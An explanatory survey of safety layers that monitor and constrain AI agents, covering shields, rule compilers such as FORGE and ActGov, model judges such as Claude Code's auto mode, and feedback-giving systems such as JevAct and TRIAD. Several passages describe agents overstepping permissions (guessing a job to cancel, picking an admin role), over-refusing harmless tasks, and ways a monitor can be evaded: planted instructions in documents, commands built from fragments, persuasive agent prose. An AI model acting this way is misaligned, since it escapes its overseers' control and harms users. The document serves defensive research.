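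Changing the rules normally means computing a new shield. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) avoids this for rules that the designer can list in advance, using a single dynamic shield that covers every combination of them. The operator chooses a combination while the system runs. If any of ten warehouse areas might be closed to robots, the shield covers all 1,024 combinations. A restriction that is not on the list still requires a new computation.

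*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) keeps the rule fixed but lets the model improve. The designer sets bounds on unknown quantities, and the shield tightens those bounds as it observes the system. For a car with untested brakes, the shield could first assume the weakest braking the designer thinks possible, then allow higher speeds once measurements showed that the brakes were better.

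In many environments no action is free of risk. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability that a violation follows even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Their shield permits actions whose risk is below a threshold, or those with the lowest risk if none qualifies. In one of their simulated environments, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents had few accidents and earned high rewards early in training. An unshielded agent learned the task reasonably well but kept slipping into the lava.

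The threshold applies to each action separately, so small risks can add up. If an agent takes a hundred independent 1% risks, the chance of at least one accident is about 63%. An operator who wants to limit the risk of a whole task has to set a much lower threshold for each action.

Pranger and Könighofer also built a software library, TempestPy, that connects shields to standard training programs for reinforcement learning. They regard the model of the environment as the main remaining obstacle. For a family of grid games, their software can write the model automatically because the game's rules already describe the whole environment, but it works only for small models because it has to store every state individually.

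### Predicting what a language-model agent will do

If nobody can write down a model, a layer can try to learn one from an agent's past runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that puts water on to boil and is then asked to fetch a parcel from the porch. The usage policy forbids the robot to leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Neither turning on the stove nor fetching the parcel breaks this rule by itself.

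ProbGuard describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. It counts how often one combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. For example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of about 0.17. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the robot will stay safe, and it intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. In one illustration the probability is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the robot's prompt. The robot can then turn off the stove before it leaves.

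A shield checks whether the agent could still avoid a violation if it acted well from now on, whereas ProbGuard estimates how likely this particular agent is to avoid one. ProbGuard therefore warns about a robot that often forgets the stove, even when the robot still has ten minutes to come back. Because the estimate depends on the agent's habits, it may be wrong after the underlying language model or the instructions change.

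Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on household tasks, using an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. Without a monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 41% of runs and completed 59% of tasks. When ProbGuard stopped the agent at a threshold of 0.9, unsafe runs fell to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10% of tasks. When ProbGuard warned the agent instead, at the same threshold, 14% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 48% of tasks. Stopping the agent therefore caused most of the drop in completed tasks. Warnings avoid much of that loss, but the agent may ignore them.

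A second test used driving software that does not rely on a language model. ProbGuard gave some warning before every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its longest average warning time was about 16 seconds. In one scenario, however, the average was 0.01 seconds, less than the 0.1 seconds the monitor needs for its calculation. At a threshold of 0.7, the longest average warning time rose to 39 seconds, but ProbGuard raised a false alarm on every safe drive.

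Each model came from only 30 recorded runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability, with 95% confidence, would take between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving. The household tasks, where they sought a stronger guarantee, would take between 530 and about 100,000. Even then, an estimate of 0.86 could mean a true value anywhere from 0.76 to 0.96, a range that includes the 0.9 threshold. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant. If the model records whether the stove is on but not whether the pan contains oil, more runs will not correct the omission.

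Other predictors don't rely on hand-picked facts. *SafePred* asks a language model to describe the short-term and long-term consequences of a proposed action, then rejects risky actions or has the agent plan again. *DreamGuard* (2026) trains a small neural network on past runs to keep a running estimate of risk, which takes less computation than querying a language model at every step. These methods can address harms that nobody has formalised, such as the missing logs, but their predictions lack the proof that a shield provides.

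### What the guarantees assume

A shield's proof holds only if its abstraction covers everything the environment can do. In the safety game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent's side wins if the environment does something the abstraction excludes, and the shield guarantees nothing after that. For example, a car can slide on ice that its designer never considered and go over a cliff, even though the shield followed its specification exactly.

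The layer must also read the current state correctly. If a faulty sensor reports ten free cells instead of six at speed 3, the shield will permit the fatal acceleration. The system must also start in the winning region, since no shield can prevent a crash if the car begins at speed 4 with two free cells. Like any other layer, a shield cannot prevent a harm that its specification omits.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model, which they consider unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment. Engineers can measure flows, distances and braking power for a water tank or a warehouse robot. An agent on the open internet can send any message to anyone, and the result depends on things it cannot observe, such as who reads the message, what a website does with a form or how another agent responds. Websites also change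 without notice, and a hostile page may adapt to the agent's behaviour.

A cautious abstraction of this environment must allow for almost any consequence of an email, including the recipient forwarding it to a competitor, so the resulting shield would forbid nearly all emails. A narrower model would permit more work, but its guarantee would fail whenever a recipient did something unexpected. A model learned from past runs has a similar weakness, because it assigns little or no probability to events that those runs never included.

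Shields are more realistic for small parts of an agent's work that a few numbers can describe. Suppose a customer-service agent has promised customers 450 euros in refunds from an account that holds 500. A check of the balance alone would allow the agent to promise another 100 euros. A shield that also tracks earlier promises would block this, because the account could not cover the total of 550. This works if nobody else draws on the account and the layer detects the agent's promises. A message such as "We'll make sure you're not out of pocket" gives no amount or date, but the customer may well read it as a commitment to pay.

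## How does a layer decide what an action means under a policy written in words?

Most usage policies are written in ordinary language, so the layer has to interpret both the rules and the actions they cover. If an agent tells a customer "We'll make sure you're not out of pocket", whether that promises a refund depends on how a customer would understand it. A rule such as "never delete shared work without permission" doesn't specify which work is shared, which commands delete it or what counts as permission. The layer needs an answer to all three before it can return a verdict.

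Some designers compile a written rule into conditions that a program can check, so much of the interpretation happens before the agent starts work. Others give the rule and the action to a model judge, which interprets both when the agent proposes the action. Compiled rules are easier to inspect and always give the same verdict on the same facts, but a person or a language model still has to establish some of those facts.

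### Rules about where information came from

FORGE, the monitor presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, takes its rules in Datalog, a language in which each rule derives new facts from known ones. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email her the summary. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The written policy forbids sending a message outside the company if untrusted material influenced it and it carries sensitive data. In Datalog this becomes:

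`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and", so FORGE denies the action *a* if *a* sends something outside, is tainted by untrusted input, and carries a secret.

FORGE records the provenance of each action, meaning the earlier events that may have influenced it, because an email command does not show where its contents came from. It keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and tool results, with an edge from each event to the later ones that may depend on it. When a language model writes a message, FORGE draws an edge to it from everything in the conversation the model received. Its rules label an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and the label for secrets spreads in the same way. Once the agent has read both the vendor's document and a confidential file, any email it writes carries both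 labels, and FORGE blocks the email if it is addressed to an outside recipient.

The edges represent possible influence, since nobody can tell from outside whether the document affected the email. An unnecessary edge can therefore block a harmless message, and a missing edge can let a leak through. The guarantee also holds only if someone has correctly labeled the data, for example by marking vendor documents as untrusted and merger plans as sensitive.

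In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, a planted notice about a compulsory audit led an agent to send the secret file to the attacker in all five trials, even though its prompt forbade leaks. FORGE stopped the leak in every trial under each of three configurations, and the agent still completed the harmless email task.

Labels that spread through a whole conversation can also block legitimate work, though. AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which some tool results contain planted instructions. FORGE's tests on it used GPT-4o, an older model, and repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results as a basic defence. With that defence alone, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 84% of ordinary tasks. A policy that forbade consequential actions after any contact with untrusted content cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but completed tasks fell to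 33%. A finer policy, which instead checked the origin of each action's arguments, allowed 0.9% of attacks to succeed by the benchmark's count and let the agent complete 63% of tasks.

### Turning permission into conditions

The finer policy separates permission for a kind of effect from permission for a particular target. The operator assigns each consequential tool to a class such as deletion, cancellation or a change of credentials. FORGE denies a deletion unless the user asked for one in the original request. For most effects, the user must also have authorised the specific target, by naming it or by giving a criterion that identifies it.

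If a user asks an agent to delete the largest file without naming it, FORGE works out which file in the listing is the largest and compares it with the one the agent is trying to delete. Under the first version of this rule, an agent that deleted the largest file and then listed the folder again could delete the next one too, because that file was now the largest. A second rule prevents this by denying the deletion if a different file was the largest in any listing in the conversation.

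These rules still depend on a function outside Datalog to decide whether the user's request asks for a deletion, and "clean up" may or may not mean delete. The function reads only the user's request, so a hostile web page cannot grant permission that the user didn't give. The rules also cover only the criteria their author foresaw. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted the best-rated hotel below a certain price, and an attacker told the agent to book the most expensive one for the same dates. FORGE's selection rule did not cover price or rating, so it allowed the booking in three runs without the repeated request.

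A FORGE rule can also consult a language model. In one deployment, a manager's assistant can ask a personal assistant when an employee is free. The reply is allowed to give times but not reasons, so the rule has a model check the text for reasons such as medical appointments or family events. That check can fail on an unusual phrase, just as a model judge can. Another rule lets project data go to a client only if the graph contains a vice-president's approval, so the agent cannot satisfy it by rewording its message.

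### Who translates the policy?

An expert can write the Datalog by hand, or FORGE can have a language model translate it from a written policy. The model first breaks the policy into numbered requirements, and every rule must cite the requirement it implements. To catch mistranslations, a model describes each rule in English without seeing the original text, and the system compares the description with the original. A model judge then uses the written policy to label actions from recorded runs, and the translator revises the rules until they agree with the labels or someone finds that a label is wrong.

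The FORGE team compared hand-written and translated versions of an airline's rules from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Under the hand-written rules, a customer may cancel if she booked within the last 24 hours, flies business class, has had her flight cancelled by the airline, or holds insurance that covers her reason. The team tested five translations on three new tasks, with five attempts at each task. The agent succeeded in all 15 attempts under the hand-written rules and in 10 to 15 under each translation, where the average was 89%.

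Seven of the eight failures were legitimate cancellations that the translated rules blocked. The main fault was that the translator had required a covered reason for every cancellation, although the airline requires one only when the customer relies on insurance. Comparison with the judge had not exposed the error because the judge had labelled all three attempted cancellations in the recorded runs as violations, so a rule banning every cancellation would have matched those labels equally well. The translator and the judge also used the same underlying model, so they could misread the policy in the same way.

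### Proving that the check is correct

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a mathematical proof. From a written request and a description of the agent, a language model produces a checking function in program code. It also produces a contract, which states what must be true before the function runs and what must be true afterwards. The system looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then tests the function and passes it to Nagini, a program verifier, which tries to prove

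{*C*<sub>pre</sub>} *p* {*C*<sub>post</sub>}.

This means that if the conditions *C*<sub>pre</sub> hold when the function *p* starts, the conditions *C*<sub>post</sub> hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the language model receives the error and revises its work.

For the shared branches, the function might take three yes-or-no inputs: whether a command deletes a branch, whether the branch is on the server, and whether the user asked for a deletion there. The contract would require the answer "deny" whenever the first two are true and the third is false. Tests could cover all eight combinations of these inputs, but a proof becomes valuable when inputs include dates, amounts or lists, because it covers every combination when tests can try only some.

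The proof shows that the function fits the contract, but not that the contract fits the request. A language model wrote both the function and the contract. If neither covers force-pushing, which can overwrite colleagues' work without deleting a branch, the proof will still succeed.

Interpretation also happens while the agent is running, because a language model fills in the function's inputs from the agent's data. Miculicich and colleagues chose a model for this step because the data may be unstructured and fixed code would be less flexible. If the model misreads "clean up old branches" as a request to delete branches on the server, the function will allow the command, and the proof will still be valid because it starts from that false input.

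### A model that may only fill in a form

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) restricts the language model's part further. While the agent runs, the layer describes each proposed action in a fixed set of records, each with a short list of possible values. Ordinary code fills in most of them, such as whether the tool deletes anything. A model fills in the few that require understanding text, such as whether a tool argument came from the user, a trusted document, planted content or the agent's own invention. Fixed rules then decide from the completed records, so text on a hostile web page can affect the decision only by influencing an entry.

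Because the records have finitely many values, a solver called Z3 can check the rules exhaustively before anyone uses them. For each safety requirement *A*, it looks for a set of records *r* and a verdict *v* such that

*r* is possible, the rules give *v* for *r*, and *A*(*r*, *v*) is false.

If it finds one, the rules have a gap or a conflict, and a language model proposes a repair. If it finds none, the rules meet that requirement for every possible set of records. This does not show whether the model will fill in the records correctly.

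One of ActGov's rules denies an action if it deletes something and the user's task did not include permission to delete. ActGov classes its records of both conditions as deterministic. The first comes from the tool's description and the second from the permissions ActGov attached to the task. If the task was to "clean up", ActGov decided whether that allowed deletion when it attached the permissions, and the rule applies that decision consistently even if it was wrong.

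Zhang and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents must follow some instructions from third parties while ignoring malicious ones. On AgentDyn with DeepSeek-v4-pro, successful attacks fell from 8.6% to 0.7%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 77% to 60%. The researchers had refined the rules for this test over ten rounds on other AgentDyn cases, with human review. When they used the rules developed for AgentDojo instead, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 76% of ordinary tasks with the rules developed for that benchmark and 22% with the AgentDyn rules.

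Of the 19 rules the paper lists, eight apply to both benchmarks. Many of the others suit only one environment, such as the rules about reading a bank balance after a payment and about links in Slack messages. A zero attack rate is also less impressive when the agent can hardly finish any tasks.

### A model judge that reads the action

Claude Code's auto mode leaves more of the interpretation to a model, but only for actions that could do real damage. Its first two tiers approve read-only tools, anything the user has chosen to always allow, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. The third tier sends everything else to the model judge, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside that folder.

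A user's standing permissions could defeat this arrangement. For example, a user tired of approving commands may have allowed every Python script, and a Python script can do almost anything. Auto mode therefore suspends permissions it detects as allowing arbitrary code, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic concedes that its list of dangerous permissions will never be complete.

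The judge's quick first stage only answers yes or no, while the second reasons through the flagged actions before deciding. Both stages use the same prompt, apart from the final instruction. A fixed part of the prompt explains how to interpret actions and permission. The user can edit three other parts: a description of the trusted environment, a list of things to block and a list of exceptions. By default, the judge treats only the code repository the agent is working in as trusted. More than twenty default block rules cover irreversible destruction, weakened security, the use of untrusted code or credentials, and interference with shared systems. The exceptions are narrow. One, for example, lets the agent install software that the project already lists as a requirement. The judge checks the block rules first, then the exceptions, and finally what the user intended.

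Under the fixed part, the judge must assess what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs it, the judge evaluates the script. If a script assembles a shell command from pieces, the judge considers the assembled command. It treats a chain of commands as one action, so that a destructive command isn't missed because a harmless one comes first. FORGE's rules, by contrast, recognise an attempt to publish code by searching for "git push" in the command. An agent that built the same command from fragments might avoid matching that condition, unless the rule's author had anticipated this.

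### How the judge reads authorisation

Anthropic tells the judge that anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" is a question, so it does not permit a repair. In a case from the company's log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the computing-cluster job whose name looked most similar. The user had authorised a cancellation, but the agent had guessed the target, and the job could have belonged to somebody else. FORGE expresses the same distinction between effect and target in Datalog.

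The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system withholds the agent's prose, because an agent might write that "the user implicitly approved this earlier" and persuade the judge. It also withholds tool results, which are the usual route for planted instructions. Suppose a file contains an instruction for the agent to send its passwords to a website for validation. The judge doesn't see the file, but it does see that the agent is about to send passwords to an unfamiliar address and that nothing the user wrote supports this.

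Under this restriction, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the judge cannot determine whether the agent found the job in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation after comparing alternatives. Giving the judge the agent's prose and the tool results as well made it perform worse on a test set of overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

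Permission is harder to trace when an agent hands work to a second agent. The second agent's instructions appear where a user's message would normally be, so a judge looking only at that conversation would treat them as authorisation. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions before the handover, while it can still compare them with what the user wrote.

Even with these rules, the judge accepts too little evidence that the user has agreed, which explains most of the misses that Anthropic examined. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the judge took this as permission for a force-push, which the user had not mentioned. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

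### A judge with selectable values

Auto mode applies roughly the same standards to every user. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model judge whose rules depend on the user. The user selects one or more constitutions, which are written sets of rules for, say, a vegan diet, Jewish dietary law or content suitable for schools. She then sets how strictly the judge should apply each one, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute requirement). A minimum set of ethical rules applies to every user, whatever she chooses. The judge can allow a plan, block it, change it or prompt her to clarify what she wants.

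The scale lets a user separate preferences from prohibitions. If she sets a vegan constitution to 2 and a nut-allergy constitution to 5, an agent planning her dinner might accept a dish with cheese if the restaurant had nothing better, but it should never order one with nuts. The numbers don't correspond to fixed conditions, so a language model has to work out what level 3 implies for a particular meal, and it may not do so consistently.

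Long policies also cause errors. When Watson and colleagues loaded 28 constitutions to plan a picnic, the planning model used only a few of them and justified its choices by citing "Rawlsian" and "Trauma-Aware" constitutions that did not exist. The superego agent also reads the planning agent's reasoning, so it can detect a harmful intention before any action reveals it. Anthropic, by contrast, withholds such text because it could mislead the judge.

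Watson and colleagues tested the universal floor on two benchmarks, but not the selectable constitutions or the adherence scale. On a set of HarmBench prompts that people had written to trick models into harmful answers, the floor reduced the attack success rate from 9.1% to 2.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.7% to 0.025%, or one case in 4,000, for GPT-4o. On AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks to carry out, the floor reduced Gemini's average harm score by 98.3% and raised its refusal rate from 52.6% to 99.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose from 72% to 100%.

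Adding the superego agent also raised refusal rates on AgentHarm's harmless tasks, from about 5% to about 75% for Gemini and from 2.3% to 52.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. A judge that refuses most harmless requests will refuse nearly all harmful ones too, so the high refusal rates on harmful tasks are weak evidence that it can tell the two apart.

Watson and colleagues then revised the judge's instructions. After a first revision, Gemini still refused about half of the harmless tasks, and they report no later figure for it. For Claude Sonnet 4, further changes reduced refusals of harmless tasks to 2.27%, the same rate as without the superego agent, with 96.6% of harmful tasks refused. The 100% refusal rate for harmful tasks in the paper's abstract comes from an earlier version that refused far more harmless tasks. The revised version's result is more convincing because it refused many more harmful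 tasks than Claude alone without refusing more harmless ones. But the researchers measured it on the same benchmark they had used to guide their revisions, so it might do less well on new tasks.

Watson and colleagues reviewed 19 supposedly harmless tasks that an intermediate version of their system had refused with Claude. They judged 11 of the refusals appropriate, such as refusing to repost other people's YouTube videos, and considered three debatable and five mistaken. However, they were assessing their own system.

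One revision made the judge assume that anyone with access to an account was entitled to use it, instead of treating them as a possible impersonator. This probably helped with harmless automation, but such generous assumptions can also lead the judge to allow harmful tasks. The revised judge let through six of 176 harmful tasks. In one, the user wanted the agent to search a doctor's email for requests for illegitimate prescriptions and confirm those that had been paid for. The judge classified this as fraud prevention and missed that the agent itself would send the confirmations.

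### The branch deletion by both routes

The agent told to "clean up old branches" has listed the branches on the shared server and now proposes to delete those that match a pattern. FORGE's authorisation rules were written for AgentDojo but can be applied here. The function that reads the request may well accept "clean up" as a request to delete, but the target condition fails because the developer named no branches and "old" sets no cut-off date. The published rule can select one record from a list, such as the oldest, but not every record beyond a certain age. FORGE would therefore deny the command.

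Auto mode's judge receives the developer's four-word request, the command that listed the server's branches and the command to delete them. The deletion matches a block rule and no exception covers it, so the verdict depends on whether she authorised it. Her request is too vague to count as authorisation, so the judge should also block the command.

The routes give different results when the request changes. Suppose the developer complains that her laptop is cluttered and asks the agent to delete a branch called "payments-2019". The branch exists on both her laptop and the server, and the agent tries to delete the one on the server. A rule that compares only names would allow this, because she asked for a deletion and named the branch. The rule's author could prevent this by making the location part of the target, but only after thinking of the problem. A model judge can infer from her complaint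 about the laptop that she meant the copy there.

Suppose she has approved deleting one server branch and later writes "tidy up the rest". The judge may treat the earlier approval as covering a dozen more branches, which is the mistake Anthropic found in its missed cases. FORGE's rule would still deny the command, because she has not identified the other branches.

If she instead asks the agent to delete every server branch whose changes are already in the main version, her request is clear and legitimate, but a rule with no exception for merged branches would block it. The judge would interpret the request correctly, but without access to the list of branches, it cannot confirm that the agent's pattern matches only merged ones. A fixed rule with access to the list could check each branch if its author had anticipated the request.

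### Two kinds of error

A fixed rule typically fails because it omits something that matters, such as where a branch is stored or the grounds other than insurance for cancelling a flight. It makes the same mistake whenever the same facts recur, which is bad for everyone affected but makes the fault easier to find and correct. ActGov's results on unfamiliar tasks suggest that these omissions become more numerous as the agent's work becomes more varied.

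A model judge handles unforeseen requests better. It typically fails by treating a vague or old remark as consent to something much larger. This is harder to fix because a stricter instruction affects every other decision the judge makes. Anthropic's attempts to reword the prompt show how quickly such changes can do more harm than good.

Fixed rules can also define consent too loosely. The airline policy in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking, but it accepts a confirmation from any point in the conversation, so a "yes" to changing one reservation can satisfy the rule for another. The shop policy in the same study accepts an earlier confirmation only if it concerned the same order and the same change. A policy writer can write that condition once and test it, whereas a model judge has to recognise each time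 what the customer's "yes" referred to.

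## How can a layer redirect an agent instead of merely stopping it?

When a layer blocks an agent from deleting branches on a shared server, nobody loses work, but the developer's repository stays cluttered. The layer can often help her more by reshaping, which means changing the action, or leading the agent to change its plan, so that the agent can still pursue the goal within the usage policy.

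### The action, the plan and the aim

A layer can try to change a single action, the plan behind it or the plan's aim. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account.

A layer could change this action by replacing the role with a read-only one. It could change the plan by refusing the role, explaining that the role grants more than the user requested, and letting the agent look for an alternative. Or it could address the aim by asking the user whether she wants to grant administrative control, or by reminding the agent that she authorised only reading. Auto mode blocked the action. Anthropic reports that in this case and two others, Claude then found a safer route or checked with the user.

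Replacing an action well requires knowing what the agent was trying to achieve, but the layer observes only actions and can at best infer the intention behind them. Suppose an agent tries to delete branches on a server, and the layer changes the command to delete only branches on the developer's laptop. This may help if the agent misread the developer's request, but if a web page planted the command, the layer carries out part of an attacker's instruction. A layer that instead returns a reason for blocking the action has less to infer, because the agent already has the plan and can repair it.

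Even a rough guess about the agent's intention can make the reason for blocking an action more useful. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, has separate verdicts for unsafe actions and for actions unrelated to the user's request. An agent that has chosen an unsafe way to do the task needs a different way, whereas one that has drifted off the task needs to return to it. In both cases the guardrail withholds the action and gives a brief reason, and the agent proposes another action from the same state.

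### The ethical governor

Around 2009, Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed the ethical governor for armed robots, one of the first complete designs for a layer that could both stop and reshape actions. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes it as a component added between the robot's control system and its actuators. The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine within set bounds.

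The control system proposes a lethal response. If the response is permissible, the governor passes it on. Otherwise, the governor replaces it with the null response, meaning that the robot does not fire, or with an acceptable alternative.

The governor stores each rule as a record. The record states whether the rule is a prohibition or an obligation, which law or order it comes from and whether it applies to the current mission. It also contains a description for human readers and a logical condition. For the ban on attacking cultural property, the condition is:

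`TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`

This is true if the robot has identified a target that is close to a cultural landmark. Obligations come only from the mission's rules of engagement, while prohibitions also come from the laws of war. A separate module turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into the true-or-false statements that the conditions use.

The governor then works through a proposed attack in this order:

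1. If the condition of any prohibition is true, it suppresses the attack.
2. If no obligation calls for the attack, it also suppresses it. The robot may fire only if the mission requires it to.
3. It searches the available weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to succeed with as little harm to bystanders as possible. The more important the target, the more harm the rules tolerate. If no combination stays within the limit, the robot does not fire.

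The search in the last step changes the attack's parameters but keeps its purpose. If the governor suppresses the attack, it reports the violated rule to the human operator and to the robot's planning system, which can look for another plan.

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor on a simulated aircraft whose controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral inside an area where the aircraft was allowed to attack. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor suppressed the attack and reported the reason.

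In another scenario, a convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a bomb release position that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The mission's rules allowed limited civilian harm for this target, so the attack complied with the usage policy.

The demonstration showed that software could apply such rules to a proposed action and adjust the action to fit. It was much weaker evidence that the robot would behave lawfully in a real war. The design assumes that the robot can tell combatants from civilians, which Arkin and colleagues acknowledge was beyond the state of the art in most situations. The group also made up the simulation's weapon data. The funeral scenario ended once the governor had reported the suppression, so it did not test whether the robot could find a better plan.

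### Silent substitution and explained refusal

The ethical governor reports what it suppresses, but a layer can also replace an action without notifying the agent. Whether this causes problems depends on how the agent keeps track of the world. A car's controller that measures its speed and distance at every step does not need a signal that a safety filter replaced its last acceleration with braking, because the next measurements will include the effect.

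A language-model agent relies heavily on the record of its requests and their results. If a layer silently changes a command so that it deletes branches only on the developer's laptop instead of on the server, and the command reports success, the agent may tell the developer that the server is clean. Or it may list the server's branches again, find them all still there, conclude that the command failed, and try a more forceful one.

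An explained refusal shows the agent that the action was not carried out and why. A good reason also shows where the boundary lies. If the layer responds that "deleting branches on the server needs the user's explicit request", the agent can rule out every other way of deleting them. After a bare "permission denied", it has to guess whether the problem was the syntax, the tool or the target. However, the explanation could also help an agent that is looking for a way around the rule.

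A layer can also edit the command and tell the agent what it changed, for example by returning "limited to local branches; nothing on the server was changed". The agent then does not have to try again and has an accurate record of what happened, but the layer still has to pick the right edit.

### Sending a draft back

*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests explained refusal mainly on customer-service agents. Its system, JevAct, lets most of an agent's messages through unchecked. It checks calls that change a record, such as cancelling a booking, and hand-offs, in which the agent transfers the customer to a person or says nothing more can be done.

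Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the company's policy into yes-or-no questions, a rule that combines the answers, and code that works out dates and amounts. When the agent drafts a call that would change a record, the code checks the facts in earlier tool results. A model called Kev answers the questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the cancellation. Kev outputs a probability for each possible answer rather than text. For these calls, an answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less.

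If a check fails, JevAct discards the draft and prompts the agent for a new one, with feedback that lists the problems. In the new draft, the agent is to correct the call, obtain missing information from the customer or explain why the request is impossible. For example, if the agent tries to cancel an uninsured economy booking made 13 days ago, and the airline has not cancelled the flight, the feedback could be that none of the permitted grounds for cancellation applies.

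The hand-off check redirects agents that are about to give up. In the telecom tasks, the agent has to guide a customer through repairs on her own phone. If the agent tries to hand her over too early, JevAct returns the troubleshooting steps that are still open. For example, the agent must ask whether she is travelling before it rules out a roaming problem.

The researchers ran every task three times with JevAct and three times without. On 114 telecom tasks from τ²-Bench, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for all eight agents, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 39.5% to 80.7%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 from 74.6% to 82.5%. On 50 airline tasks, where the hand-off check was switched off, four of six agents improved by this measure and two did worse. On a third benchmark, which has no written policy, all nine agents improved by this measure,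 by 0.1 to 9.6 points, but five of them solved fewer tasks in at least one of the three runs.

The telecom gain disappeared when a different language model simulated the customer. The share of tasks solved in all three runs then changed by −1.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.9 to +4.4. The large improvements may therefore depend on how the simulated customer reacts to the agent's instructions.

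JevAct also misses many mistakes. In a replay of 260 airline calls, Kev caught 32 of the 101 incorrect ones and raised two false alarms on the 159 correct ones. Of the incorrect calls, 42 failed none of the compiled questions, because the questions covered the airline's policy but not the customer's request. Feedback based on such questions can get an agent to follow the policy but still leave it doing something the customer didn't want.

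### Does the reason matter?

A refusal might help only because it makes the agent try again. An experiment with JevAct tested this by flagging every record change once, whether or not anything was wrong with it. In a single trial on the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 50% of tasks without JevAct, 50% with these flags and 72% with the full system. The code checks alone raised its success rate to 68%, so much of the benefit came from fixed rules about dates, amounts and records.

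In a later test, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, solved 32% of tasks in all three runs without JevAct and 42% with it. But having the model take a second look at every change, or flagging changes at random, helped just as much. Unlike GPT-4.1, it apparently needed only another attempt, without being told what was wrong.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of refusing an action from the effect of explaining the refusal in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They studied layers that predict an action's consequences, as *SafePred* does, and explain each block to the agent. In one experiment, they kept the verdicts but replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders.

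With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, this raised the score for staying within permissions by 3.46 points out of 100 compared with the normal explanations, but lowered the score for completing tasks by 10.49 points. For this agent, the blocks alone seem to have provided the safety, and the explanations helped it finish its work.

When Zhao and colleagues also reversed the verdicts, so that the layer approved actions it classified as risky and blocked those it classified as safe, the safety score reached 90.1, but the score for completed tasks fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a test of feedback has to measure completed tasks as well as violations.

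The predictor was less effective in another condition, where agents could consult it but made the final decision themselves. On office-style tasks, they changed their next action after 88% to 95% of consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0% to 20%. Two of the four agents scored slightly worse on safety with the advice than without it. All four scored better when the layer could block actions, although one completed noticeably fewer tasks.

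The suggested alternative also has to be possible. In one household task, an agent was about to pour water when the layer's feedback led it to try a precaution first. The precaution could not be carried out in the simulation, and after the attempt failed, the agent poured the water anyway.

### Keeping the legitimate part of a task

Explanations are especially useful when only part of a plan is harmful. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the bug report contains a planted instruction to upload the source code. A layer that can only allow or block may stop the whole task, including the bug fix.

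*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a layer called TRIAD with three verdicts. "Proceed" lets the action run, and "refuse" ends a task that is harmful as a whole. "Update" returns an explanation of what is wrong and prompts the agent for a new plan that keeps the legitimate goal. In the bug example, the agent would drop the upload and continue with the repair. TRIAD checks the revised plan before anything takes effect.

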